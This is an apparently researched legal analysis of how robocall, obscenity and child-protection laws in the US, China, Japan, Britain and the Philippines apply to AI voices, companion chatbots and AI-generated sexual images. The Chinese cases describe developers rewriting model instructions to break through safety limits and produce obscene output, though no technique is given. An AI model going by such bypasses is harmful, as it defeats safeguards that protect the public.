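The FCC has ruled that the TCPA has no exception for technology claimed to be equivalent to a live agent. It thereby rejected in advance the argument that an AI agent phoning people does the work of a live employee because it answers in real time and plays no recording. The FCC relied on its 2020 decision about soundboards, systems that let a human agent respond by clicking on recorded clips. If soundboard calls are robocalls even when a person chooses every line, calls made without that person would seem to be robocalls too.

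An Illinois federal court took a narrower view of what it means to make a call "using" such a voice. The plaintiff argued that the ban covers a live operator's call if a recording plays at some point. The court disagreed because making a call means dialing, placing or initiating it, according to JD Supra's *Illinois District Court Holds Introduction of Prerecorded Message During Call*. This reasoning would not help a company whose AI agent speaks from the first word, but it might help one whose employee says hello and then hands over to the AI. No court appears to have ruled directly on a conversational AI agent in 2025 or 2026.

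When software changes a live caller's voice into someone else's, the recipient still hears a fake voice, but the FCC's stated reason for calling AI voices artificial does not quite fit because a person is speaking. The ruling also covers only outbound calls, so a customer who calls a bank and reaches an AI agent has no claim under it.

The recipient's consent removes most of the remaining protection. A company can lawfully use a cloned voice to call someone who has agreed to receive artificial-voice calls from it. The caller must say who is responsible for the call, and sales calls must offer a way to opt out, but the 2024 ruling does not require the caller to reveal that the voice is synthetic. The TCPA also does not require consent from the person whose voice the caller cloned.

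The voice ban mostly does not cover text messages, because they are silent. A California federal court rejected a claim over job offers texted by a chatbot called Mya, according to Manatt's *Chatbot Not a Voice for TCPA Purposes*. A Texas court reached a similar result in June 2026 on a complaint about "pre-recorded text messages", according to TCPAWorld's *CASE DISMISSED* (2026), though the plaintiff had no lawyer and did not answer the motion to dismiss. Texts may still break the separate ban on automatic dialing systems. That ban depends on how the equipment stores or produces telephone numbers, so it makes no difference whether a person or a chatbot wrote the text.

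In January 2026, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, decided *Howard v. Republican National Committee*, in which the party had texted a video containing a recorded voice. The file downloaded automatically, but the recipient had to press play, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *Ninth Circuit Holds that Texts Are “Calls” Under the TCPA* (2026). The court held that the text was a "call" but that the party had not made it using a prerecorded voice. Kelley Drye's *TCPA Tracker* (2026) explains that the ban covers how someone begins a call, not a recording that merely accompanies it. By contrast, a Georgia federal court found in a case against 1-800-Flowers that texts were not covered at all, as another *TCPA Tracker* (2026) reports. Since *McLaughlin*, such disagreements can last until the Supreme Court or Congress settles them.

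*Howard* makes it fairly clear that the ban does not cover audio posted online. If a voice file attached to a text is outside the ban, there is even less reason to apply it to the same file on a social network, because nobody has made a phone call. Kramer could have posted his fake Biden recording on X without breaking either the TCPA or the caller ID rules. The TCPA also does little to restrict the provider of the voice software, because it binds whoever makes or initiates the call, and Eleven Labs had supplied a tool that someone else used to prepare one.

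### New rules, or fewer

The FCC tried to fill some of these gaps in August 2024. Its *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers From Unwanted Robocalls* (2024) proposed a definition of an AI-generated call. Under the proposal, callers would have had to get consent specifically for AI calls and disclose the AI during the call. The privacy group EPIC and other consumer advocates supported these ideas and warned in particular about interactive calls and clones of real people's voices.

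The industry's response shows that it is easier to apply an old statute to new technology than to add duties to it. The trade association INCOMPAS had agreed that the TCPA's existing protections apply to AI voices. But when the FCC proposed the new duties, INCOMPAS and the Cloud Communications Alliance (2024) argued that the agency lacked authority to expand the use of the TCPA in this way. That argument is more likely to succeed after *McLaughlin*, because judges do not have to accept the FCC's interpretation of the TCPA.

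By 2026 the FCC was considering looser rules. Its draft order for the 30 September meeting, *Rules and Regulations Implementing the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991* (2026), would let callers treat a request to stop as applying to only one category of informational robocall and choose the one method people can use to make that request. The draft is not specifically about AI, but AI-voice calls depend on the same consent.

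A petition to the FCC from the Club for Growth, a conservative economic policy group, would go much further. If granted, it would let political callers use artificial or prerecorded voices, expressly including AI-generated ones, in calls to mobile phones without consent. The FCC invited comments on 4 September in *Consumer and Governmental Affairs Bureau Seeks Comment on Petition for Expedited Waiver* (2026). The group says the change would help campaigns reach voters in more languages and make polls more accurate (Swenson, *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms*, 2026). Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Swenson that it could weaken a major deterrent just before an election. The petition was still pending on 20 October, two weeks before the midterms, according to The Dispute Index's *Political AI robocalls without consent* (2026).

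Kramer's $6 million fine would still stand under such a waiver, because it was for using a false number. But a campaign that cloned an opponent's voice and displayed its own number would no longer need consent to call mobile phones. Anyone who wanted to stop it would have to rely on laws against deception and voter intimidation, the kind of law under which New Hampshire failed to convict Kramer.

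## Who makes an obscene text when a chatbot writes it?

Chinese courts have so far treated a chatbot's operators as the makers of its obscene output, at least when the operators deliberately removed its limits on sexual content. On 3 December 2026 an appeal court in Shanghai upheld prison sentences for two people behind Alien Chat, a companion app whose users had sexual conversations with AI characters. Unlike a blocking order or a robocall rule, an obscenity offence punishes someone for making or spreading the material, so a court has to decide who did that.

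The convictions rest on Article 363 of China's Criminal Law, according to the legal technology site ComplexDiscovery. The provision applies to anyone who makes, copies, publishes, sells or disseminates obscene articles for profit, and Chinese courts count electronic texts and pictures as such articles. The offence is against public order and requires no victim, so it applies even if everyone involved is a consenting adult.

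### Alien Chat

The two defendants, whom the press calls by the pseudonyms Wang and Li, began developing the app with others in May 2023, connected it to an overseas language model and released it the following month. The Nanjing newspaper 扬子晚报 reports these details from the trial judgment in *国内首例AI服务提供者涉黄案”二审宣判，法院改判两被告人犯制作、传播淫秽物品牟利罪，刑期未变* (2026). Police arrested both defendants in April 2024, after users reported the app. By then it had about 116,000 registered users, of whom some 24,000 had paid a total of 3.63 million yuan, or roughly $520,000.

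The police evidence came from a random sample of 150 paying users and 12,495 segments of their chats. Examiners judged 3,618 of the segments (29 per cent) obscene. These came from 141 of the 150 users, which is probably the more damaging figure because it suggests that nearly everyone who paid had at least one such conversation. The sample excluded the roughly 92,000 people who registered and never paid.

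In September 2025 the Xuhui District People's Court in Shanghai convicted both defendants of making obscene articles for profit. It sentenced Wang to four years in prison and Li to eighteen months. The judges relied mainly on the developers' repeated changes to the model's standing instructions. They found that without those changes the model would not have kept producing obscene text. According to *AI software under lens for facilitating porn talk* (Cao, 2026), they also found that the changes served to make sexual conversations smoother, not to improve performance. The wording of the instructions helped to prove intent. *China's First AI Pornography Case Is Adjourned at Second-Instance Trial* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Alien Chat's review process covered only the characters' background descriptions, not the conversations.

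### Two verbs

The authorities soon agreed that Wang had committed a crime, but they kept changing the charge. A Beijing News report, 刘 (2026), *国内首起AI开发者涉黄获刑案二审宣判，罪名微调、刑期不变*, traces the charge through seven stages.

| Stage | Obscenity charge | Charge of illegally using an information network |
|---|---|---|
| Police open the case | None | Yes |
| Police detain Wang | Making | No |
| Prosecutors approve the arrest | Making and disseminating | Yes |
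| Police refer the case for prosecution | Making | Yes |
| Prosecutors indict | Disseminating | No |
| Trial court convicts | Making | No |
| Appeal court rules | Making and disseminating | No |

The network offence covers, among other things, setting up a website or online group for illegal activities, and carries at most three years in prison. It might have let the court avoid the question of authorship, but the prosecutors dropped that charge, so the case depended on the difference between making and disseminating.

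A private chat with an AI character is hard to classify as either making or disseminating an obscene text. Making requires an author, even if nobody else sees the text, and the user's part in producing each reply makes it doubtful that the company is the author. Disseminating requires an audience, though the disseminator need not have made the material. The company has no stock of material to spread, because the text does not exist until the user types something, and each reply goes only to the person who helped produce it.

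The prosecutors charged Wang with disseminating obscene material, so they did not have to prove who had composed the chats, but they did have to treat thousands of one-to-one exchanges as distribution. The trial court accepted, according to Zhang, that the content lacked the characteristics of dissemination, and it convicted the defendants of making obscene material instead.

The court then gave two reasons for calling the developers the makers. The first, a factual one, was that they had played a decisive role in producing the content by changing the model's instructions. The second was that China's 2023 Interim Measures for generative AI services, a set of administrative rules, give providers the responsibility of a content producer. The factual reason is much better. An administrative rule can make a company answer for content as if it had produced it, just as an employer may have to pay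 for an employee's mistake, but the rule doesn't establish that the company produced it.

It is also slightly unclear what the court found obscene. Cao reports that the court treated the software itself as obscene material because it so often generated sexual content. On that view there would be little doubt about who made the obscene material, since nobody disputes who made the software. But the police sampled and counted chats, and the other reports describe the chats as the obscene articles, so Cao's account may be a loose summary of the judgment.

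### The appeal

The Shanghai No. 1 Intermediate People's Court heard the appeal on 14 January and 21 May 2026. It adjourned the first hearing because the technology was complicated and the court wanted to consider whether authoritative experts should explain it. Wang's lawyer, Zhou Xiaoyang, had asked for expert witnesses and for an experiment to test whether the same instructions would necessarily produce pornographic replies.

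"Necessarily" is a poor test, because a language model's answers vary and hardly any instruction makes a particular reply inevitable. A better experiment would run the same conversations with and without the developers' changes and count the obscene replies in each set. This would also address Zhou's main technical point, that the foreign models of the time were prone to pornographic replies anyway. However, the experiment would require the 2023 version of the model, and AI companies regularly retire old versions.

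The appeal court changed the offence to making and disseminating obscene articles for profit but kept both sentences the same. Reporters learned this from a defendant's family and from Zhou, and neither the Beijing News nor the Nanjing newspaper gives the court's reasons. The new wording implies that the appeal judges found some dissemination where the trial judges had found none.

They could have reached that conclusion in at least two ways. One is to consider the private chats together. Anyone could join Alien Chat and 24,000 people paid, so the company was supplying obscene text to the public, even if each person got a different text. Xu Hao, a Beijing lawyer, had made a similar point to China Daily in January, saying that the chats may appear private but the models and platforms behind them are public. The other way depends on how this app worked. It ranked popular characters and rewarded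 the people who wrote them, and a character passes from its author to many users, much as a story does. The first argument would apply to almost any commercial chatbot that produces obscene text, and the second to far fewer.

The unchanged sentences are weak evidence of how serious the judges considered the added offence, because Article 363 sets the same penalties for making and for disseminating, and Chinese appeal courts may not increase a sentence when only the defendant has appealed.

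### Control in the Yuyao case

A court in Yuyao, in eastern Zhejiang province, addressed authorship more directly in a case about pictures. The main defendant, Zheng, had been an AI programmer at a large Chinese games company. After he found a foreign sex chatbot in July 2024, he formed a team of six with a colleague and people he had met online. Their service opened on an overseas platform in January 2025. Customers bought credit, chose a character and generated a sexual chat, and could then spend points on pictures to go with it.

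The operation had generated more than 370,000 still pictures and 6,000 animated ones by the time police shut it down. Its income was about $24,000, or some six cents a picture. In 2026 the court convicted all six people of making obscene articles for profit and gave them sentences ranging from three years and one month to three years and ten months. None of them appealed, according to the most detailed account of the case, *训练”AI模型输出淫秽图片牟利，开发者获刑* (2026), in the newspaper Legal Daily (法治日报).

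The defendants argued that users had chosen the characters and typed the requests. The court agreed, but said users had done so only within a technical framework that the defendants had already built. It held that the defendants had substantive control over the model's output and that their conduct directly caused the obscene pictures. A provider therefore "makes" obscene content when it uses technical means to break through a model's safety limits and so gets the model to produce that content.

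Judge Zhu Zhanglin, who handled the case, defined making as expressing particular ideas or feelings in an obscene article by conceiving, designing or arranging it. This definition fits the users at least as well as the developers. A user who picks the character and describes the scene has conceived the resulting picture, while Zheng probably never saw it. Zheng controlled the kind of picture the system would produce.

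Control over the kind of picture may still be enough. Suppose a studio draws erotic pictures to order. Even when the customer describes the scene in great detail, few people would say that the studio made nothing. The studio's artists, however, see each picture and can refuse one. An image generator works without anyone looking, so the Yuyao court in effect held the developers responsible for a general decision, made in advance, to let such pictures through.

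The control test has a more serious weakness. Every provider builds a framework within which users act, writes instructions for the model and can influence what it produces. If that counted as making, every provider would be the maker of everything its system generates. The Yuyao ruling is narrower because it concerns people who deliberately broke through safety limits. Judge Zhu said that a general model with content filters is not in itself a tool of crime, and that the defendants had turned it into one.

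### Counting what a machine makes

Chinese sentencing in obscenity cases depends heavily on the number of items involved, and the thresholds predate generative AI. Under a 2004 interpretation by the country's top court and top prosecution office, 200 obscene electronic pictures or texts are enough for a conviction under Article 363. Five times that number makes the circumstances "serious", punishable by three to ten years in prison. Twenty-five times, or 5,000 items, makes them "especially serious", punishable by at least ten years.

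In Yuyao, examiners checked a random sample of 12,500 still pictures and found more than 9,000 obscene. That number alone exceeds the threshold for especially serious circumstances, and at the same rate, about 270,000 of all the still pictures would be obscene. The court nevertheless described the circumstances only as serious, and the longest sentence was under four years.

Judge Zhu's remarks help explain this. She said courts should reasonably limit counts inflated by the technology, since AI can produce pictures in bulk at the press of a button, and should distinguish bulk generation from generation on request, and public spreading from closed exchanges. A Beijing Youth Daily commentary, republished by 千龙网 as *越狱”AI大模型造黄，研发人员获刑冤不冤？* (2026), likewise treats the growth in volume as a reason not to apply the old standards mechanically. This is sensible, but people can no longer use the tariff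 to predict a sentence. A developer would expect ten years from the 2004 figures but four from the Yuyao judgment.

### When the user is the seller

Some cases about AI-made pornography involve no dispute over authorship. In Jinhua, another city in Zhejiang, a former restaurant waiter named Chen ran dozens of online groups for fans of Chinese comics. He let members vote on a character, uploaded that character's picture to an AI image tool, and generated, selected and adjusted the results. He sold the pictures in bundles for 5 to 20 yuan. One buyer, who had paid 10 yuan for what he thought was a set of comic drawings, went to the police in January 2026.

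Police found six other people doing much the same. Together the seven had sold more than 130,000 pictures for over 160,000 yuan in just over a year (中国新闻周刊 [China Newsweek], *确认了：系淫秽物品！陈某（00后）等7人获刑*, 2026). Cao (2026) reports in *Calls grow to curb obscene content generated by AI* that police had originally announced eight detentions. On 26 October 2026 a court convicted the seven of making, copying, selling and disseminating obscene articles for profit. It sentenced them to between eight months and two years, but suspended all the sentences because they had no criminal records, had handed over their earnings and had admitted guilt.

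Article 363 easily covers what Chen did. He chose each picture, looked at it, kept it and sold it to strangers, so it hardly matters that he couldn't draw. The article also covers the case of a man in Hubei province who used AI tools to write pornographic stories in late 2022 and early 2023 and sold them for 15 to 30 yuan each. A court sentenced him to ten months.

In Jinhua, the courts treated the person using the AI tool as the maker, and the reports mention no charges against the tools' providers. In Shanghai and Yuyao, the courts treated the providers as makers, and the users faced no charges. These results are compatible because the courts in each case convicted the people who made money from obscene material and had deliberately arranged for the AI system to produce it. China has also convicted people whose role fell between user and provider, who sold AI tools and tutorials for making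 pornography, according to an incident entry in OECD's *AI Systems Used for Large-Scale Production and Distribution of Obscene Content* (2026).

### The case for the developers

Zhou began his defence of Wang by arguing that the chats were private. They were one to one, nobody published them, and users had steered the conversation, so he asked whether the users had come to any harm. South China Morning Post's *Jailed Chinese AI chatbot developers appeal in landmark pornography case* quotes an unnamed analyst's reply that a model designed to produce explicit content endangers society and disrupts public order even if the chats are private. This fairly describes what Article 363 protects, but it will not convince anyone who thinks the law should require harm to somebody. Xu added a more concrete worry about minors. Judge Zhu's remarks in the Yuyao case suggest a compromise in which a closed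 exchange reduces the sentence but does not excuse the offence.

Users' own testimony supported the argument that they were the authors, because it showed that they had actively led the model towards sexual content. Copyright law also gives the defence some support. *涉人工智能典型案例* (2025), a collection of AI cases from the Beijing Internet Court (北京互联网法院), includes one in which a person named Li used the image generator Stable Diffusion to make a portrait of a young woman at dusk. The court held that the picture was Li's own work because Li had selected the model, written the prompts and adjusted the settings. On that reasoning, a person who prompts an obscene picture would seem to be its author too.

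Chinese copyright courts, however, disagree about the provider's role when users generate pictures of Ultraman, a Japanese superhero. A Hangzhou court found that the users infringed directly and that the platform only contributed, because it knew or should have known about the infringement and did too little, according to the lawyers Song and Wang. A Guangzhou court found that the platform itself infringed, according to Ma, Xu and Wu (2026) in *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026*. Copyright law also has a different purpose from criminal law, because it determines whose creative choices deserve protection. A court could find both that a user made those choices and that a company knowingly ran the business that turned them into obscene pictures.

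Yan Erpeng, a law professor at Hainan University, objected that the developers had only provided a tool and, at most, helped users to generate pornography. He questioned whether the helpers should be punished when the users faced no charges. The users were not charged because Article 363 does not apply to a person who writes a sexual chat for private enjoyment rather than for profit. This strengthens Yan's objection, because the developers would then be helping people to do something that is not a crime under that article. The courts can avoid this result only by treating the developers as makers in their own right, so much depends on how broadly they interpret the verb "make".

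Technical neutrality is the idea that someone who supplies a tool with lawful uses is not responsible for other people's misuse of it. A Beijing court rejected a version of this defence in 2016, when it jailed managers of the video player company Qvod for disseminating obscene videos. Judge Zhu rejected it again in Yuyao. The defence is reasonable for a company that offers a general-purpose model, and the judge's description of such models comes close to accepting it. It is weak for someone who has altered the tool to do what is forbidden. Zhou pointed out that Wang had not developed the underlying model, but this hardly helps the defence, since the court blamed Wang for the changes.

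The argument from fair notice needs more care. Zhou said that Alien Chat was already running before China had rules for generative AI. The Interim Measures appeared on 13 July 2023 and took effect on 15 August, as 李 (2024), in *机遇与挑战｜生成式人工智能法律合规*, records. The app had opened in June. But it kept running for about eight months after the rules took effect, and the court found that the defendants knew of them and still neither carried out a security assessment nor registered with the authorities. (The South China Morning Post at one point puts the rules after the arrests, which contradicts its own dates.)

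The court convicted Wang and Li under Article 363, not for breaking those rules. The article is decades old, and anyone in China who sells sexual writing knows that it is risky. They had fair notice that the content was illegal to sell, but less notice that a court would regard them as having made it, and the prosecutors themselves chose a different verb. But both verbs are in the same article and carry the same penalties, so the dispute is more about how Wang broke the law than about whether a careful person could have seen the danger.

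The trial court's use of the Interim Measures raises a better objection. Only China's national legislature can create crimes, but government departments issued the Measures. If "producer responsibility" under an administrative rule helps decide who "makes" an obscene article, the departments have in effect widened a criminal offence after the app was launched.

Zhou's last argument was that a start-up in such a new field should have received a warning and a chance to correct its product. Regulators often do this. China's top court also told the legislature in March 2026 that courts had respected a "margin for error" in technological innovation (Dang 2026, *China's top court says it treats AI cases with care*). It's hard to know whether a warning would have changed anything at Alien Chat, because sexual conversation was apparently a large part of what people paid for.

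### A provider that changed nothing

Suppose a company offers an ordinary chatbot with all its safeguards in place, but some paying users still get it to write obscene stories. The Yuyao ruling would probably not make the company criminally liable, because the company did not bypass any safety limit. The Shanghai trial court's finding about the developers' decisive role would not apply either. Only the idea that every provider bears a producer's responsibility would cover this company, which is a good reason not to read that idea into a criminal offence.

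The company's position gets worse once it learns what is happening. Under Chinese criminal law, a person who knows that a harmful result will occur and lets it happen acts intentionally. If a company learns from complaints that subscribers regularly obtain obscene text, and keeps charging them without doing anything, it is no longer easy to distinguish from one that planned it. But the argument would then rest on knowledge and inaction, and would not require the company to control the output. A separate offence covers internet companies that neglect their security duties. It applies only after a regulator has ordered them to correct the problem and they have refused, so they would get the warning Zhou wanted.

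Civil law in China is moving in the same direction. MLex's *China top court issues first AI dispute guidelines, leaves copyright questions open* (2026) reports that the Supreme People's Court issued a 24-article opinion on AI disputes on 7 September 2026, drawing on existing statutes. A provider may be liable if it fails to act in time after someone notifies it that its system has generated infringing content. CADE's *China’s Supreme People’s Court issues AI-generated content guidelines* explains that users who deliberately prompt harmful content may be liable too. In January, a Hangzhou court had dismissed a claim against a provider whose chatbot gave a false address for a university campus. Liang, a lawyer who analysed the case, describes the approach as fault-based. In its opinion, the Supreme People's Court also promises severe punishment for people who use deepfakes to commit obscenity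 crimes, but it does not explain when a provider counts as the maker.

*Who bears responsibility for AI-generated child pornography?*, a University of Passau study, concludes that companies that tolerate such abuse can be prosecuted under German law, though it concerns images of minors.

The rule against breaking through safeguards leaves a gap. A developer could train a model with no limits on sexual content, or choose one that somebody else had released without any, and run exactly the same business as Zheng without removing any safeguards. A court would surely want to convict, and would have to rely on the developer's design choices and purpose. *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (段, 王 and colleagues, 2026) reports that China has since adopted specific rules for companion chatbots, which took effect on 15 July 2026. These rules don't settle what "making" means in the Criminal Law.

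### Japan

Article 175 of Japan's Penal Code forbids distributing obscene documents, pictures or electronic records, displaying them in public, and keeping them in order to sell them. It does not punish making them, so it avoids much of the difficulty of deciding who made a chatbot's text. The maximum penalty is two years in prison and a fine of 2.5 million yen, far below China's.

In April 2025 Japanese police arrested four people for allegedly selling posters of AI-made nude women on internet auction sites. Media reports described these as the country's first arrests for selling obscene images made with generative AI. It made no difference that the women did not exist, because Article 175 protects public morality, not the person depicted. In October 2025 Tokyo police arrested a man for allegedly publishing AI-made sexual images of female celebrities online. Under Article 175 these cases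 resemble the Jinhua one, because each suspect was accused of offering finished pictures to other people. The police therefore did not need to ask whether the suspect or the software had created them.

A case like Alien Chat would be harder to prosecute in Japan. Prosecutors would have to show that the company distributed an obscene record by sending each user a private reply. A Supreme Court decision of November 2014, about a website from which customers downloaded obscene videos, would help them somewhat. The defendant argued, in effect, that the customers had fetched the files themselves. The court held that the site's operators had distributed the files, because a customer's click only triggered an automatic transmission that the operators intended.

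A prompt is in some ways like that click, since it triggers an automatic reply from a system the company put online. But the videos already existed, and the operators knew what they were. A chatbot's reply does not exist until the user asks for it, and the company may not have intended the system to send anything like it. A Japanese court could easily extend the 2014 reasoning to developers like Wang or Zheng, who wanted users to receive sexual content. It would have more trouble with a provider that had tried to prevent such content, since Article 175 requires intent.

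## Does child protection law cover a child who does not exist?

Britain and the Philippines punish realistic sexual images of children whether or not the child exists. Japan's child pornography law requires a real child, and American law mostly covers images of invented children only if they are obscene. Obscenity offences protect public morality, but lawmakers wrote child protection offences mainly to protect children who are abused to make such images. An image generator can produce these images without that abuse.

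The statutes differ most clearly in how they treat altered photographs of real children, realistic images of children who do not exist, and drawings or written stories.

| Country | Altered photograph of a real child | Realistic image of no real child | Drawing | Text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Child pornography | Punishable if obscene, with some protection for possession at home | Same as for a realistic image | General obscenity law only |
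| United Kingdom | Same offence as a real photograph | Same offence as a real photograph | Separate, lesser offence | General obscenity law, mainly for publishing |
| Japan | Child pornography if it depicts the real child | Obscenity law only, mainly for distributing | Same as for a realistic image | Obscenity law only |
| Philippines | Child sexual abuse material | Child sexual abuse material | Child sexual abuse material | Apparently covered, since the definition includes written material |

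### Why American law needs a victim

In *New York v. Ferber* (1982), the US Supreme Court let states ban the sale of sexual images of children even when the images were not obscene, mainly because of the harm done to children in making them. Each image is a lasting record of a child's abuse, so circulating it hurts the child again, and sales give people a financial reason to abuse more children. In *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), the court let states punish possession at home too, to reduce demand.

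Congress went further in 1996 and banned any image that "appears to be" of a minor engaging in sexually explicit conduct. It already knew about altered photographs. The Justice Department's brief in the later case, *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition*, recounts a Senate report on people who took innocent pictures of children from magazines and catalogs and altered them on a computer.

The US Supreme Court's *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002) struck down the ban on sexually explicit images of what "appears to be" a minor. The ban covered films with youthful-looking adult actors as well as computer images, and it made no allowance for artistic value. The ruling also held that *Ferber* does not apply when no child took part in the production, which matters more for AI. A computer image of an invented child does not record any abuse, and making more such images does not require any.

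The court did not rule on altered photographs of real children because nobody had challenged that part of the 1996 law. Such photographs remain in the federal definition of child pornography, in the U.S. Code's *Definitions for chapter*. The definition covers an image created or modified so that "an identifiable minor" appears to be engaging in sexually explicit conduct. The child must be recognizable, perhaps by a face or a birthmark, but prosecutors do not have to prove who the child is.

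Congress responded in 2003 by replacing "appears to be" with "indistinguishable from", meaning that an ordinary viewer would think the child was real. This wording covers photorealistic AI images but not drawings or cartoons. But the constitutional objection from 2002 still applies if the image is not obscene, and a separate provision lets most defendants avoid conviction by proving that nobody used an actual minor to make the image.

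Congress also created an offence based on obscenity, which the First Amendment does not protect. The U.S. Code's *Obscene visual representations of the sexual abuse of children* (section 1466A) applies to anyone who knowingly produces, distributes, receives or possesses an obscene visual depiction of a minor engaging in sexually explicit conduct. Depictions include drawings, cartoons, sculptures and paintings, and prosecutors do not need to show that the minor exists. A second version of the offence replaces obscenity with a looser test, but a federal trial court in Iowa found that version unconstitutional in *United States v. Handley* (2008).

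Under *Miller v. California* (1973), a work is obscene if it meets three conditions. First, the average person, applying community standards, would find that the work as a whole appeals to a "prurient" interest, roughly a shameful or morbid interest in sex. Second, the work shows sexual conduct in a patently offensive way. Third, the work as a whole lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. A single picture from an image generator is easier to judge by this test than a film, because the picture seldom comes with a story that might give it serious value.

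The test also applies to drawings. In *United States v. Eddie Seaton*, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit upheld a conviction under section 1466A for receiving anime images. Seaton objected that the images showed no real children, but the court held that obscene images are unprotected whether or not the children are real. In March, his lawyers asked the Supreme Court to take the case (Hall and Carpenter, 2026, *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*).

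A chatbot's written story falls outside both statutes because it is not a visual depiction, but general obscenity law may still cover it. In *United States v. Whorley* (2008), another appeals court upheld convictions that included some for emails describing the sexual abuse of children only in words. Many of Grok's pictures of girls in bikinis are probably outside both statutes too, because a picture must show sexual acts or a "lascivious exhibition" of the genitals, anus or pubic area.

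### The images on Anderegg's laptop

In October 2023 Meta reported an Instagram account to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US national reporting centre. The account had apparently sent AI-made sexual images of children to a minor. Investigators traced the account to Steven Anderegg, a software engineer in Wisconsin. The government says he made hundreds of such images with Stable Diffusion, an image generator that people can run on their own computers. Prosecutors concede that the images in the charges depict no actual child and cannot be linked to one.

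The Justice Department's indictment, *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg* (2024), has four counts. Three charge Anderegg with producing, distributing and possessing obscene images in violation of section 1466A. The other, under a different section, charges him with transferring obscene matter to a child under 16. The distribution and transfer counts concern 7 October 2023. The production count begins on 20 October, so it concerns later images that he may never have sent to anyone.

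In February 2025 the trial judge dismissed the possession count and kept the other three. The government appealed, and on 25 August 2026 the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Wisconsin, Illinois and Indiana, upheld the dismissal. The court's reasoning, which Lee (2026), in *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg*, set out for all three judges, comes down to four premises:

1. Under *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the state may not punish someone merely for possessing obscene material at home.
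2. The exception in *Osborne* exists to protect the real children in the images.
3. This count concerns possession at home, and the images show no real child.
4. The Supreme Court has already rejected the government's other reasons for making an exception.

It follows that the government cannot convict Anderegg on this count. Section 1466A remains valid for other conduct.

The government attacked the first premise by arguing that *Stanley* covers only pornography with adults. The court answered that *Stanley* depended on where the material was, not what it showed. Prosecutors also argued that section 1466A requires a link to interstate or foreign commerce, which Anderegg's laptop supplied because it came from abroad. But the film reels in *Stanley* had almost certainly crossed a state line too. *Court Rules That Constitution Protects Private Possession of AI-Generated CSAM* (Pfefferkorn,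 2025) reports that the trial judge thought accepting this argument would make *Stanley* "a dead letter". That seems right, since almost everything in a modern home has crossed a border.

The fourth premise is weaker. The ban the Supreme Court considered in 2002 covered images whether or not they were obscene, and the Court might accept a weaker reason for banning only obscene ones. The Seventh Circuit recognized this difference but considered itself bound because the government offered the same reasons again. The full opinion, reproduced in Law.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026), addresses each reason.

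Prosecutors said abusers could use the images to groom children. The court acknowledged that abusers do use obscene images this way, but that is a better reason to punish someone for showing them to a child, and Anderegg still faces a charge for that. Prosecutors also said the images might make abuse seem normal to viewers. In 2002 the Supreme Court had asked for a much stronger and more direct connection between such images and abuse, and the government brought no new evidence of one. The Seventh Circuit reviewed the research itself and found it inconclusive. In a 2021 study by the US Sentencing Commission, 43.9 per cent of people sentenced for possessing child pornography had also engaged in aggravating conduct, before or at the same time. This cannot show that the images caused the conduct, and the study concerned images of real children.

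The government's third reason for the ban was that it would shrink the market for images of real abuse. The Supreme Court replied that if computer-generated images were good substitutes, few people would risk prison by abusing a child to make real ones.

The last reason has grown the most in strength since 2002. When an AI image looks exactly like a photograph, prosecutors may struggle to prove that a real image is real, and investigators may spend time looking for a child who does not exist. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that year that the government might one day have a compelling interest in regulating some lawful images if technology made the laws against real abuse unenforceable. Failed prosecutions would be good evidence that this has happened. But investigators mostly begin these searches after someone shares an image, and the state may already punish sharing. An image kept on a laptop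 takes up their time only if police seize the laptop.

Judge Lee, joined by one colleague, wrote separately to ask the Supreme Court for guidance if a suitable case arises. In November, Calvert (2026) agreed in *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must in the Age of GenAI* that the Court needs to clarify the law.

The ruling protects AI users mainly when prosecutors can prove that someone had an image but not where it came from. Anyone who keeps an image that he generated at home has also produced it, and the trial judge refused to extend *Stanley* to production. The Seventh Circuit did not consider that question because the government had appealed only on possession. Production carries a minimum of five years in prison, while a first offence of possession has no minimum. A person who uses an online generator arguably also "receives" the image over the internet, and *Stanley* gives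 no right to receive obscene material that way.

### The pseudo-photograph

Britain avoided most of these difficulties by defining the prohibited image by its appearance. The Protection of Children Act 1978 originally covered indecent photographs of children. In 1994 Parliament added the "pseudo-photograph", an image made by computer graphics "or otherwise howsoever" that appears to be a photograph. If the image gives the impression that the person shown is a child, the law treats it as showing a child. The same applies if the predominant impression is of a child but some physical features are an adult's, so the law can cover an AI-generated image that puts a schoolgirl's face on an older body.

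Parliament was thinking of scanners and photo editing software, but the definition doesn't depend on how the picture is made. Prosecutors can apply it to a realistic AI image without an analogy or a generous reading. They also don't have to establish whether the child is real, so the problem of proof that worries American judges hardly arises. In October 2024 a court in Bolton sentenced Hugh Nelson to 18 years in prison for offences that included using software with an AI function to turn ordinary photographs of real children into abuse images.

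In *Goodland v. DPP* (2000), a man had taped together parts of two photographs. The High Court held that the result was not a pseudo-photograph because it obviously did not look like one photograph. AI tools produce images without such visible joins. Better technology therefore brings more images within the British definition, while in the United States it makes the distinction between real and invented children harder to apply.

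Drawings are covered by a separate 2009 offence of possessing a "prohibited image" of a child. The image must be pornographic and grossly offensive, disgusting or otherwise obscene. The maximum sentence is three years, compared with ten for making a pseudo-photograph. Parliament thus kept a distinction between realistic and unrealistic images, which applies whether or not the child exists.

The word "indecent" also sets a lower threshold than the American obscenity standard. In January 2026 the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds abuse images online and gets them removed, reported sexualized images of girls aged about 11 to 13. Users of a dark web forum said they had made the images with Grok. The IWF considered them criminal under British law, in the least severe of three categories. The examples that Australia's regulator had reviewed that week fell short of Australia's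 threshold, though they may not have been the same images.

### Japan's missing child, and a broader law in the Philippines

Japan's 1999 child pornography law covers visual depictions of a child, defined as a person under 18, and Japanese courts take this to mean a real person. The leading case concerned a man who had made computer graphics from old nude photographs of girls. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction in January 2020, ruling that the law applied even if the girls had turned 18 by the time he made the pictures. An AI-altered photograph of a real child can therefore be child pornography if it still depicts that child.

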